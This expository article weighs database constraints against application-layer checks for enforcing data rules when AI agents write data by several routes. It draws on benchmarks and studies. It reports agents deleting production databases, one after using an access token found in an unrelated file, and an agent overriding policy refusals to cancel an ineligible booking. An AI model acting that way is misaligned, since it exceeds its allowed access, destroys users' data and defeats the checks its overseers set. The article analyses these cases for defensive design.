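# Enforcing data rules in the database when AI agents can choose how they reach it

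## Invariants, tools and the routes by which an agent changes data

An invariant is a statement about stored data that must be true after every completed change. Most organisations that keep records rely on invariants, for example that no two patients share a record number, that every invoice belongs to a customer, or that refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid. Programmers can check an invariant in the software that sits above a database, or declare it in the database, which then tests every write it receives. Research on how databases should do this goes back to the mid-1970s. The choice matters more with AI agents, because an agent often has several ways of reaching the same data, and the people who deploy it may not decide in advance which one it will use.

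### Agents, tools and transactions

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a task, requests an action, receives the result and requests another, until it finishes or hits a limit. The agent acts through tools, which are named operations that developers describe to the model along with their inputs. The model produces only text, such as the name "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. A tool handler is the code that runs when the agent calls a particular tool. It reads the inputs, may check them, and performs the operation.

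Tools differ in how much they let an agent do. A handler for "issue refund" does one thing. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave their test agent a tool called "run", which sends the database whatever statement the model writes, so the agent can do anything its database account permits. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, describes agents as a new class of client for data systems, one that interprets requests, plans operations, puts the results into words, remembers things for later, and acts by writing data, sending messages or starting workflows. Of these activities, writing data is the one that can break an invariant.

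A relational database keeps data in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property, such as the amount paid. Programs read and change rows with statements in SQL, the standard language for these databases. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. If a program adds a refund and lowers a customer's balance in one transaction, and the balance update fails, the database discards the refund too.

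The storage layer is the database engine and the rules it applies to every write, whoever sends it. The application layer is all the code above that, including tool handlers, services and scripts. A constraint is a rule declared in the database, and the engine rejects any write that would break it.

### A shop and its eight rules

Consider a shop with an orders table and a refunds table. An order row holds the amount the customer paid. A refund row holds an order number, an amount, a request number, a status (draft, approved or paid), the names of whoever requested and approved it, and a reference to the return record that the warehouse makes when goods come back. An agent handles most of the customer service. The shop has eight rules:

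1. A refund has a positive amount and belongs to an existing order.
2. There is one refund per request number.
3. A paid refund never returns to draft.
4. Refunds on an order never total more than was paid.
5. The amount comes from a stored return record.
6. Whoever requested a refund does not approve it.
7. The payment provider sends the money once.
8. The goods really were faulty.

Checking rule 1 requires only the new refund and one order. Rule 2 guards against repeats, since an agent that gets no reply may send the same request again. Checking it requires comparing the new row with the existing ones. Checking rule 4 requires adding the new refund to earlier ones. If a customer paid 100 and has already been refunded 60, a further refund of 30 is allowed but one of 50 is not, although either row looks ordinary by itself.

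Rule 3 is a different kind of rule, because "draft" and "paid" are both legal statuses and only comparing the row before and after the change reveals a violation. *Integrity control in relational database systems* (Grefen and Apers, 1993) formally distinguishes the two kinds. A state constraint is a function that takes one database state and returns true or false. A transition constraint does the same with a pair of states, the old and the new.

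Rules 5 and 6 depend on where a value came from and who acted. An amount of 50 that a model made up looks the same as one that a handler copied from the return record. Rules 7 and 8 concern events outside the database, a bank transfer and a broken kettle, so strictly they are not invariants of the stored data, though the shop's owner cares about them just as much.

### Seven write paths

A write path is any route by which something can change stored data, whether or not anyone designed it as one. The refunds table has at least seven:

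- The refund tool, whose handler inserts a row when the agent calls it.
- A second tool that edits orders. When the agent removes an item, the handler lowers the amount paid and adds a refund for the difference.
- Generated SQL, which the agent composes itself and sends through a general tool such as "run".
- A script the agent writes. It opens its own connection, perhaps with a password from a configuration file, runs once and disappears.
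- A bulk import, in which a person or an agent loads thousands of old refunds from a file.
- A schema migration, meaning a change to the structure of the tables. Migrations often rewrite existing rows, for instance to fill a new status column.
- An administrator's console, where someone with full rights types a correction by hand.

The tool that edits orders can break rule 4 without changing a refund. If it lowers the amount paid on an order from 100 to 50, an earlier refund of 60 is now more than the amount paid. A check that exists only in the code that creates refunds will miss this.

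Most of these routes existed before agents, but an agent can switch between them during a task and may find some that nobody has listed. Kaya and colleagues describe three such incidents. In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted an application's production database during a declared code freeze. In February 2026 a coding agent working on a migration for DataTalks.Club ran a command that tears down infrastructure, using an out-of-date record of what existed, and deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. In April 2026 an agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, where teams test changes. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups.

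All three agents destroyed data rather than breaking a rule about it, and they did so beneath the database engine, where no constraint would have stopped them. The incidents are evidence about the routes by which agents can reach data. At PocketOS, the agent had a path from the staging task to the production volume that nobody there had designed.

### From many proofs to one

The case for a single check rests on a short argument. Call a state of the database reachable if some sequence of completed changes leads to it from the starting state. Write I(s) for "the invariant holds in state s", and w(s) for the state that results when writer w makes its change in state s. The invariant holds in every reachable state if two conditions are met:

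- It holds at the start: I(s₀) is true.
- Every writer preserves it: for every writer w and every state s, if I(s) is true then I(w(s)) is true.

The proof is by induction on the number of changes. The invariant holds in the initial state s₀. If it holds after n changes, it also holds after n + 1, because the next change comes from some writer and every writer preserves the invariant. For a rule such as rule 3, each change must also pass a test on the pair of states s and w(s).

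Grefen and Apers call a transaction that meets the second condition "safe", meaning that it leads from any correct state to a correct state. They distinguish this from a transaction that is correct only with respect to one given state. The difference is roughly that between a proof and a passed test. A handler that always refunds 20 is correct for an order with 100 paid and nothing yet refunded, but it breaks rule 4 if 90 has already been refunded.

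If the checks sit in the handlers, each write path needs its own proof for each rule. With seven write paths and the six rules that concern stored data, that makes 42 claims to prove, and a new tool adds six more. Changing a rule also means rechecking every write path. No such proof is possible for generated SQL, because an arbitrary statement can set any amount to any value. Generated SQL is an unlimited supply of write paths, each of which might run only once. Bhayani makes the same observation from an engineer's perspective in *Databases Were Not Designed For This*, noting that an agent with a database connection is not a known, finite set of code paths.

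The check can instead go where every write must pass it. The database then carries out a change w in state s only if I(w(s)) is true, and otherwise leaves s as it was. If it accepts the change, the new state satisfies the invariant, because the check has just tested that. If it refuses, the state is still s, which already satisfied the invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how w works or who wrote it, so it covers the refund handler, next year's migration and a statement that a model has just written.

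When the database rejects a change, it relies on a transaction to ensure that no part of the change remains. A transaction may also break a rule partway through, for example while splitting one refund into two, as long as the data satisfies the rules when the transaction ends.

The argument guarantees only I, so a refund of the wrong size still goes through if it stays within the limit. An agent could also empty the refunds table without violating rule 4. All constraints are true of an empty table, according to a commentary on relational databases published by Redgate, a database software company.

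### Two assumptions

The single proof needs two things to be so: nothing goes around the check, and the check can see everything that the rule mentions.

In *The Relational Model for Database Management*, Codd (1990), who invented the relational model, required a rigorous proof that no lower-level language a database supports can bypass its constraints. He added that one failed attempt to bypass them does not prove this in general. But Redgate notes that SQL products let users turn constraints off, usually to load initial data.

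Placing the check inside the database process is not enough if writes can bypass it. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) describes an extension to the PostgreSQL database that enforces rules spanning several tables. The prototype works only if every relevant write calls the extension's own functions, because it does not intercept plain SQL that omits them. Kalumin and Deshpande also grant that standard middleware could enforce the rules if all writes had to go through it. The argument therefore favours a single compulsory checkpoint, whether or not it is in the database. The database is the usual candidate because every path in the shop's list ends there.

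Rule 8 is the clearest case in which the need to see everything is not met, because the database records only what someone entered about the kettle, not whether it was broken. Grefen and Apers state that integrity, in their sense, means agreement with the declared rules. It doesn't guarantee that the data match the real world or are complete. Zhang similarly says that no mechanism inside a data system can establish that an operation represents what the user wanted. Rule 6 can also fail if every agent and employee connects through one shared account, because the database may then have no trustworthy record of who requested a refund and who approved it.

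A check can also miss other writes in progress. The induction took changes one at a time, but real databases run many transactions at once. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) state the classic remedy. If each transaction preserves correctness when run alone, the database can preserve it overall by ensuring that the combined result matches running the transactions one after another in some order. PostgreSQL does not ensure such a result by default. Two refunds of 60 on an order of 100 can then each pass a check that adds up existing refunds, because neither check counts the other, unfinished refund.

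When a database keeps several copies of the data, merging them also changes the data, so the merge has to preserve the invariant too. *Complete CALM* (2026), a theoretical work on when such copies need to coordinate, counts merging two copies among the steps that lead to a reachable state. For example, each copy might accept a refund of 60, and the merged data would then contain refunds totaling 120.

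### From Codd's tenth rule to SQL written by agents

Codd argued for central enforcement long before AI agents used databases. In 1985, when vendors were relabelling older products as relational, he published rules that a database had to meet to qualify. The tenth, integrity independence, requires that users can define integrity constraints in the database's own language and store them in its catalog, the part of a database that describes its contents, rather than in application programs. Codd explained why in his 1990 book. Constraints concern everyone who uses the data, not just one programmer, and compliance should not "depend on any voluntary action whatsoever by any user or programmer". Business policies and regulations also change, and changing one stored statement is easier than changing many programs.

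In practice, database products could not yet hold every constraint, and Codd already knew of users who had to put some in their programs. His book calls this temporary and advises writing such checks so that someone can later find and remove them. SQL has had a command for rules across any number of tables, CREATE ASSERTION, since 1992, yet Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system that supports it, Oracle 26ai, with significant limitations. Most products enforce keys, references between tables and conditions on a single row. Checking more complex rules takes a lot of computation, and the amount is hard to predict. Enforcement of those rules moved into the application layer, where developers also wanted it for other reasons.

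Grefen and Apers saw the weakness of that arrangement in 1993, when they distinguished three places to put responsibility for integrity. If it lies with application designers, integrity depends on many programs that are always changing. If it lies with transaction designers, applications may use only predefined transactions, which they judged hardly feasible where many transactions are ad hoc. If it lies with the database, arbitrary transactions can run, but applications lose some flexibility in how they handle violations. A fixed set of agent tools is close to a set of predefined transactions, while an agent with "run" produces many ad hoc ones.

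Enforcing rules in the application layer worked tolerably for decades. Bhayani attributes this to an unwritten contract that the caller was an application people had written, reviewed and tested before it reached the data. Kalumin and Deshpande argue that this contract is breaking down. Agents increasingly send statements straight to the database, often knowing only its schema (the definition of its tables), and much of the code they run is discarded after a single task. Any rule in that code is discarded too, and in a small probe of their own, models left out every check that the prompt did not mention. The database is then the only component that outlasts everything that writes to it, and the last place where a bad write can be reliably stopped. Part of this is a forecast, since they describe disposable application code as something people envision. Even without such code, a single agent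 with "run" and permission to write to the shop's refunds table can bypass the checks in the refund handler.

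## What happens when the rules live only in code above the database

Programmers left gaps in application-layer checks long before AI agents were in use, in code they had designed, reviewed and run for years. Their record is a baseline for judging what models do.

### Gaps in code that people wrote

In Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for web applications, developers can put a rule about stored data in the database as a constraint or in the application code as a validation, which runs when the application saves an object. Nothing keeps the two consistent. In twelve popular open-source Rails applications, as they stood around 2020, nearly a quarter of the rules in the application code were missing from the database, including rules that required 88 fields to be unique. In 133 other cases, the code and the database had conflicting rules for the same field. For instance, the task manager Tracks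 allowed descriptions of 300 characters in its code but 255 in its database.

A rule that exists only in an application's validation code isn't enforced when someone writes to the database by another route. The code of Spree, an online shop, required every line of an order to refer to an existing product, but the database had no such constraint. When an administrator accidentally deleted a product record directly in the database, the page for an order that included it crashed. The forum software Discourse came with import scripts that bypassed its own validations. Other rules were missing from the application instead. More than 1,000 text fields had a length limit in the database but none in the application, so a user who typed too much could get a crashed page instead of a helpful message.

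Some rules, such as the limit on refunds, take several reads and writes to check, and another request can interfere in between. Database transactions can prevent this, but developers often write their own protection in the application, using locks or a last check before saving. In *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 91 pieces of such code in eight popular open-source applications, three of them online shops. They judged 71 critical because the code protected operations such as checkout and payment. They found faults in 53 of the 91 (58%), and 28 of those had severe consequences, such as charging customers the wrong amount. Developers confirmed 33 of the faulty cases.

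The researchers found this code by searching for words such as "lock" and "consistency", so in nearly every case a developer had already seen the danger and tried to deal with it. The sample would mostly miss code where nobody had noticed the danger.

Locks caused the most trouble, and developers misused them in 36 of the 65 cases that relied on them. Spree locked a row outside a transaction, so the lock ended as soon as the statement returned. Broadleaf, another shop, kept its locks in a table of limited size and discarded old ones when the table filled up, so a customer could add an item during checkout without paying for it. In five cases, developers forgot to protect a procedure at all. Spree protected the handlers that returned web pages but not those that did the same jobs and returned JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. An agent would probably call the JSON handlers.

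Developers had reasons for writing this code. Ten of the 91 cases coordinated work across several web requests, and eight included operations outside the database, which an ordinary transaction doesn't cover. In four tests where many users wanted the same rows, the hand-written versions also handled 63% more requests on average than database transactions did.

All of this evidence predates agents that write to databases. It shows how often careful people get such checks wrong, but not whether models do better or worse.

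### SQL written by models

When a model is the writer, much depends on whether anyone states the rules. In a probe published in October 2026, Kalumin and Deshpande used an example database of eight tables. Three held people, students and instructors, and three more held posts, texts and videos. The researchers chose six rules that the schema did not declare. Two required IDs and email addresses to be unique across all the tables of people, and two required the same of IDs and names across all the tables of content. The fifth limited each instructor to five advisees, and the sixth required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

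For each of the six rules, they described one insert or update and had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each write SQL for it five times, for a total of 60 responses. They then repeated the exercise with all six rules stated in the prompt.

Without the rules, none of the 60 responses contained any checks. No model could have guessed the limit of five advisees from the table definitions, but the models also didn't check whether an ID was already in use, even though most programmers would expect IDs to be unique. An agent is in the same position when it has a schema and a connection but the rules are in a handler it never calls.

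Stating the rules helped a great deal, but the results varied:

- 40 responses added a condition that made the statement do nothing if it would break the rule.
- 15 ran a check first and raised an error if it failed.
- 4 had no check.
- 1 was empty.

The 40 are a mixed result. A database treats a statement that changes no rows as a success. If the shop's agent inserts a refund this way and the amount is over the limit, the data stays correct, but the agent has to check the number of changed rows to learn that the customer won't get the refund. Otherwise, it may report that the refund is on its way.

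Few of the checks would have been safe with other writes in progress. Only one response used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous writes, which is to run the transaction at the strictest isolation level and retry if it fails. Some locked whole tables, including one that locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row. Others took a lock that works only if every other writer takes it too. When asked to make the same change under the limit on advisees, one response took such a lock and another sent a plain update without it. Together the two break the limit, even though each statement may look reasonable to a reviewer.

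The probe was small, with ten responses for each rule in each condition. Kalumin and Deshpande classified the SQL by reading it and did not run it against a live database. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a working agent would see an error or a row count and could try again. So the 60 out of 60 result is good evidence that models don't add rules nobody has told them about, but weaker evidence about how a current agent performs when it is given the rules.

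### Agents whose tools do not check

Many agents have no SQL access and act only through named tools. Developers could then put every rule in the tools' handlers, but some handlers check very little. Most measurements of the consequences come from τ²-bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and the benchmark scores a run mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

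The airline tools leave the model to enforce most of the policy. The tool that cancels a reservation may check only that the reservation exists, although the policy allows cancellation only under certain conditions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on the 50 airline tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs and completed only 8% of the tasks on all five attempts. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error, so the log would have looked normal to an operator.

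Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted individual writes instead of whole runs. With a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 as the agent, 234 of the 353 state-changing calls in the airline tests (66.3%) broke the policy. Much of that figure depends on one clause, which requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the figure falls to 36.8%. In the shop tests it was 30.8%.

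The shop's tools check more of the rules themselves. The cancellation tool, for example, rejects a request unless the order is still pending and the reason is valid. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports that no model in the benchmark's shop transcripts repeated a once-only operation on the same order, because the tools reject such calls. The check in the handler was enough for an agent that can act only through those tools.

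A written policy also leaves out some rules. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a customer, Alice, asks an airline's AI agent to add a bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The policy required the agent to identify the user, and the tool required a reservation number, but neither required the reservation to belong to that user. To search for such faults systematically, Quan and colleagues had a model derive 551 rules from the prompts, the tool definitions and general knowledge of each business, then built a test for each rule where they could. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of the rules, and agents using Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121.

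About half of the 89, and over a third of the 121, were rules that appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. Almost all the cases of acting on another customer's property broke these unstated rules, and they succeeded because the tools accept any customer's object. The counts measure how many weak points a determined tester can find, not how often ordinary customers hit them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke only 6 rules when the simulated customer simply made the request. It broke the rest when the customer did things like give misleading information or state a false premise.

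An agent can also be given a rule without the facts it needs to follow it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark built around actions that look proper from the conversation but break an organisation's policy because of an attribute or past event the agent can't see. The shop's refund limit would be such a case if the refund tool returned the amount paid but not the earlier refunds. Those refunds would still be in the database, where a check could read them.

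### Checks above the database that worked

None of this shows that a check has to be inside the database. Several groups put a gateway, a service that allows or refuses each request, between the agent and its tools, and it worked well. In τ²-bench the agent can reach the data only through its tools, so a gateway there is the compulsory checkpoint that the single proof requires.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks that read the database before each write and block any write that would break a rule. The success rate with gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result came from fewer runs and was not repeated. In the shop tests, where the tools already had their own checks, the gateway added little.

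Yu and colleagues' gateway cut the share of writes that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The number of airline writes counted also fell, from 353 to 116. A gateway that refused everything would also score well on this measure, but the agent completed tasks more consistently with this gateway than without it. In the airline tests, though, refusing a write can be enough to pass, because the right outcome in 24 of the 50 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used is to change nothing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports better compliance with no loss of task success on airline and shop tasks.

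Zhang and colleagues compared stopping the agent with only telling it about the rules, using one set of 16 rules that a model had compiled from the airline policy. They ran the agent, based on Qwen3-235B, 100 times in each of four setups. In the table, a wrong write is any write that isn't in the benchmark's correct solution, even if it breaks none of the 16 rules.

| What happens around a write | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong write | Writes that broke a rule |
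|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Tool results also show what the rules permit | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| The write is refused once, but goes through if repeated | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| The write is refused every time | 54% | 35% | 0 |

Showing the agent what the rules permitted removed most of the violations, but only refusals it could not override removed them all. When the agent could override a refusal, it sometimes did, in one run because of a colleague's supposed verbal assurance. It also cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture". The three assisted setups passed similar numbers of tasks, given the margins of error.

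The gain also depends on the model. Qwen3.6-35B attempted a write that broke one of the rules in only 7 of 200 runs, and the gateway made no measurable difference to its success. Enforcement is therefore unlikely to raise the completion rate of an agent that rarely breaks a rule, but it is still needed when a rule must never be broken, because even 7 in 200 is too many.

The value of a compulsory check depends on the rule it applies. One of Reddy and colleagues' four checks was right in all 161 of its refusals and accounted for nearly all the improvement, while another was right in only 5% of its refusals. Yu and colleagues used a model to turn the written policy into rules and had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One policy clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that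 blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it. A wrong constraint in a database would be just as obstructive and would affect more programs.

### Clean data and unfinished work

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of leaving the rules to the database in *The Third Restructuring of Software Form*. They argue that models will take over most business logic, and that this is tolerable because a model doesn't have to be reliable if the storage layer enforces the critical rules. Their example is a factory schedule in which a machine can run only one operation at a time and an operation can't start until the ones before it have finished.

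In the first experiment, a simple program stood in for the model. It started with a valid schedule of 200 operations on 10 machines and moved a chosen fraction of the operations to random machines and times. A uniqueness constraint in SQLite, a small database engine, prevented double bookings. A trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically when a table changes, rejected operations scheduled too early. The stored schedule never broke a rule, even when the program moved 30% of the operations, and handling all 200 took about a millisecond.

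At 30%, however, the database rejected 45 operations and stored only 155. The stored schedule is feasible, meaning nothing in it conflicts, but a factory that followed it would leave 45 operations undone. Some of the stored operations were probably wrong too. The program had moved about 60 operations and the database rejected 45 in total, so at least 15 or so of the moved ones must have been stored because they broke no rule. Lin and colleagues accept this limit in general terms when they call the database an "arbiter of consistency" and not an "arbiter of fact".

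In a test with a real model, Qwen-Plus tried twenty times to schedule three jobs on three machines, with no tool to help. All twenty schedules had a machine doing two things at once, and 18 also ran operations out of order. The schedules looked plausible because their average length was 8.9 time units, close to the 9 that the shortest valid schedule takes. The database rejected all twenty, which kept out the bad schedules but left no usable one. The empty table still met the constraints, as it did for the shop's refunds.

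The same model succeeded when Lin and colleagues told it to use a solver, a conventional program that searches for the best schedule. It requested the solver in all ten trials and reported the correct length each time. On larger problems the solver usually finished in well under a second, but one with 12 jobs and 12 machines took almost ten seconds. The solver produced a good schedule, but it did not replace the constraints, which would have stopped a bad one from any source.

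Lin and colleagues also tested what happens when a programmer forgets a check. They wrote the rules for machine use, order and capacity twice, once in application code and once in the database, and both versions caught every violation. When they removed the capacity check from the application code, it let through schedules that exceeded capacity, while the database version still stopped them. The test illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it, because the researchers chose which version would lose its check. The database would have accepted the same schedules if someone had forgotten to declare the capacity constraint, although it has to be declared only once.

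An agent can also obey rules enforced outside a database and still fail to finish its task. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for the control rooms of electricity grids. A layer around the model enforces four rules, such as a ban on unapproved side effects and a limit on the number of steps. None of the four failed in 590 runs, which still allows for a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%. The assistant completed its task in 93.7% of the runs. Success also required the model to choose the right tool, supply the right inputs and present the right facts, which the layer could not ensure.

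Many of an agent's errors are writes that the rules allow. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 35% of runs with Qwen3-235B contained a wrong write even when the gateway refused every violation. With Qwen3.6-35B, most of the runs that went wrong made the right kind of change with the wrong details, such as another flight or another payment method. The customer was entitled to a change, so no rule about eligibility could have caught the error. A constraint on refunds would also miss the error if the agent refunded 30 on an order when it should have refunded 20.

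Quan and colleagues estimated that, with either model, a check on the final data could miss about 60% of faulty runs. Around 40% of the faulty runs changed nothing in the database. In such a run, the fault might be that the agent told a customer something false. Another 20% or so ended in a state that a correct run could also have reached. Bob's reservation with an extra bag is one of these. Bob could have asked for the bag himself, so a constraint that reads only the reservation would accept it. To stop that write, the database would also need a trustworthy record of who was asking.

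## Deciding which layer should hold each rule

Programmers were arguing about where to check data long before agents could write to databases. The argument is often confused because "putting rules in the database" can mean either writing short declarations, such as a constraint that keeps amounts positive, or running program code inside the database, as a trigger or a stored procedure (a program that clients call by name). Many of the best objections apply mainly to the program code.

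### The case for the application

Most web developers keep nearly all their logic in the application. The official Ruby on Rails guide *Active Record Validations* gives the usual reasons. Validations in the application work with any database product, end users can't bypass them, and they are easy to test and maintain.

The software engineer Brandur, in *Code in database vs. code in application*, guesses that 95% of developers would never think of writing a stored procedure, and mostly agrees with them. Brandur's objections are practical:

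- A trigger has side effects that nobody sees in the application code. A programmer who inserts one row may change several others.
- Editors and debuggers work poorly with code inside a database, and the tests usually sit with the application anyway.
- Changing a stored procedure takes a migration that contains a complete new copy of it, so programmers lose the line-by-line history that version control normally gives them.
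- A company can run its application on more machines when traffic grows, but the database is often a single choke point.

A constraint on amounts has no side effects, rarely changes and adds almost no work to a write. Brandur favours strict schemas and accepts triggers for a few small jobs, such as stopping two kinds of account, stored in separate tables, from sharing an ID.

Marston (2012) goes further in *The Case Against Intelligent Databases*. His software package runs a company's orders, stock and accounts on the customer's choice of four database products, so he would have to maintain four versions of any rule he wrote as a trigger. He accepts primary keys and unique keys in the database but treats foreign keys (references that must match a row in another table) and column constraints as optional. He puts a rule such as "no supplier with a status below 20 supplies more than 500 of any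 part" only in his application, which checks it before sending any SQL and can tell the user what to correct. A raw constraint error would mean little to that user.

This works because Marston's application is the only program that accesses the database directly. Even file imports and requests from other systems go through its code. Travers (2012), who works on the accounting package LedgerSMB, asked in *A Reply to Tony Marston's advocacy of unintelligent databases* how many of Marston's databases are on customers' premises and how he enforces the arrangement there. That is its weak point, because anyone who administers the server can open a console and write to the tables, whatever the supplier intended.

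Some developers would leave even required-column constraints and unique indexes out of the database. They argue that two accounts with the same email address are unlikely because the application checks for an existing account first, and that duplicates are harmless if the application identifies users by ID. They would rather make duplicates harmless and ask whether the business needs uniqueness at all. Long (2017), in *Guaranteed Consistency*, replies that application code alone cannot prevent conflicting data. Two requests can both check for an existing record before either saves one. Whether that matters depends on the rule. A shop may be able to tolerate a duplicate email address, but two refunds for one request number pay the customer twice.

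Frequent change is a stronger reason to keep a rule in the application. Tolkachev's *Where Business Logic Lives* gives pricing, promotion codes and fraud thresholds as examples. A team can deploy application code in minutes, while a schema change needs a planned migration. Adding a constraint to a table of 500 million rows is enough work to be its own project.

Other rules apply to only one use of the data. *Rails Validations vs Postgres Check Constraints* (2015) gives the example of users who must enter a first and last name only when they create invoices. That check can stay in the invoicing code. The shop might also require its agent to write a sentence explaining each refund. Old refunds loaded from a file have no such sentence, so a constraint would needlessly reject them.

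The database may also be unable to enforce a rule. Many large companies give each service its own database, and a foreign key can't refer to a row in another database. If the shop kept orders and refunds in separate databases, neither could enforce the limit on refunds by itself. Tolkachev points out that Google's Spanner has no triggers or user-written stored procedures, and that Amazon's DynamoDB lacks those as well as check constraints and foreign keys. Shopify splits its data across many databases and checks references between tables only in its Rails code. Tolkachev thinks this works because all of Shopify's writes go through Rails and the company has invested heavily in those checks, and warns smaller teams against copying it.

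### The case for the database

Data usually outlives the programs that use it. Sivers (2015) explains in *Simplify* that he had kept the same database and tables since 1997 while rewriting the code around them in Perl, PHP, Rails, PHP again, plain Ruby and JavaScript. Each time he had to reproduce the same logic, such as how to verify an invoice or mark an order as paid, so he decided to move it into PostgreSQL as constraints, triggers and functions.

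His readers were divided. One suggested that the database had lasted so well because it contained only data. Another said that complex code inside Oracle had tied his company to it for years longer than the company wanted. Others asked about testing, version history and load. Sivers answered that he worked alone, had tests, had deliberately committed himself to PostgreSQL, and would deal with load if it became a problem. His experience is good evidence that rules need to be kept somewhere that outlasts any one program, but much weaker evidence on whether a large team should put all its logic in the database. Simple constraints offer most of the same durability and leave less code to move if the team changes database products.

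Travers says check constraints become "irreplaceable" once a second application starts entering data. A team can perhaps trust its own application to check its input, but two applications can't safely trust each other. Brandur calls letting several applications write to one database "borderline sin", because nobody knows who owns the schema or how to coordinate changes to it. Avoiding this is sensible for a new system, but a database that already has several writers still needs protection.

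Tolkachev describes how more and more people and programs come to write to the same database. A second team connects directly because that is easier than building an interface, a reporting job starts writing totals back, and a partner gets an account meant to last one quarter. Five years later, nobody has a full list of the writers. Even a database that belongs to one service is also changed by repair scripts, administrative tools and occasional commands typed by hand.

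Travers and Marston also disagreed about where to enforce the rule that accounting entries must add up to zero within each transaction. Travers considers the check simpler in the database, where one SQL sum replaces a loop. Marston has programmed it many times and finds it easier in the application. Either version can be correct, but for a shared ledger, ease of programming matters less than whether another program can post an unbalanced entry without running the check.

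Sources also disagree about how strict to be at the start of a project. The Dynamic Rubyist, a newsletter for programmers, advises caution, because developers don't yet know all the rules and are wrong about some they think they know. An unnecessary check can cause problems much later that are hard to trace. Borretti, in *You Need More Constraints*, recommends starting with the strictest possible schema, because dropping a constraint is trivial, but adding one after bad data has accumulated can take months. Borretti is more convincing on rules that nobody seriously doubts, such as that refunds must be positive. The newsletter's caution suits guesses about the world, such as that every customer has two names.

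Borretti also ranks rules by how hard they are to enforce. Rules about one value or row are easy, while rules that compare a row before and after a change need triggers. Rules that span several tables are "very hard to enforce in SQL", so Borretti leaves them to the application. Under that ranking, the shop's limit on refunds would stay in application code, even though a violation costs the shop money. But enforcing such a rule correctly in every handler is no easier. Kalumin and Deshpande's prototype also suggests that databases could enforce more of these rules with acceptable overhead.

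### Checking in both layers

Official Rails advice now leans towards using both application checks and database constraints. A second Ruby on Rails guide still says that logic belongs mainly in the application's models. But it also says that checks in the models can't guarantee that references between tables stay valid, and it recommends adding database constraints where appropriate.

In *Validation, Database Constraint, or Both?*, Prior (2017) explains that a constraint protects the database against bad data from any source, while a validation helps a user correct a mistake. He says a rule must have a constraint if its purpose is to keep bad data out of the database, and should have a validation if the user can fix the error. Some rules need both, but many need only one.

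In Prior's example, an application encrypts each new user's password before storing it, and a validation requires the encrypted version to be present. If a bug stops the encryption, the validation sends the user back to the registration form with an error message about a field that isn't on it. Without the validation, the database rejects the write, the application reports an error and the developers learn about their bug. The user can't register in either case. Borretti similarly prefers such failures to bad data, because an error is temporary, but bad data stays and causes more errors.

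The same division between handler checks and database constraints suits an agent. A check in the refund handler can return an error right away, explaining that only 40 of the customer's 100 remains to refund. The constraint still enforces that limit if the agent skips the handler.

Keeping a rule in both the application and the database creates two copies that can stop matching, as happened in the Rails applications described earlier. In Tolkachev's example, a regulation forces a change to an application's check, but nobody updates the database constraint. When someone finally tightens the constraint, the migration fails on 4,000 old rows that the application had accepted. Tolkachev blames teams that check in both places without deciding which copy is authoritative. He recommends making the database's copy authoritative for a small set of simple rules and using the application's copy to provide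 better error messages.

Drift between the handler's rules and the database's does less harm when the database is stricter, because the database rejects any forbidden write that the handler allows, and somebody notices. When the handler is stricter, everything looks fine until a write arrives by another path and breaks a rule that people thought was in force.

A framework can avoid some of the duplication by reading the schema and deriving its own checks, as *Let's talk about frameworks, DBA edition* proposes. This is practical for required fields, lengths and lists of allowed values, but a framework can't easily translate a rule written as a trigger.

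### One service that every write must pass through

A fourth option is to put the rules above the database and make them impossible to bypass. *My Database is a Web Service*, an early argument for this design, calls for a single well-designed interface instead of a mix of stored procedures, triggers, raw SQL and client-side checks.

A shared library of checks is similar but weaker, because it covers only the programs that import it, and a script that an agent has just written in another language may not. A service can be compulsory if it has the only account that can write to the tables. In Kalumin and Deshpande's view, such middleware only changes where their proposed components would run. In the shop, the refund tool, the order tool, generated SQL, scripts and imports would all have to go through the service. Migrations and the administrator's console are harder to include, because the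 people who use them need rights over the tables themselves.

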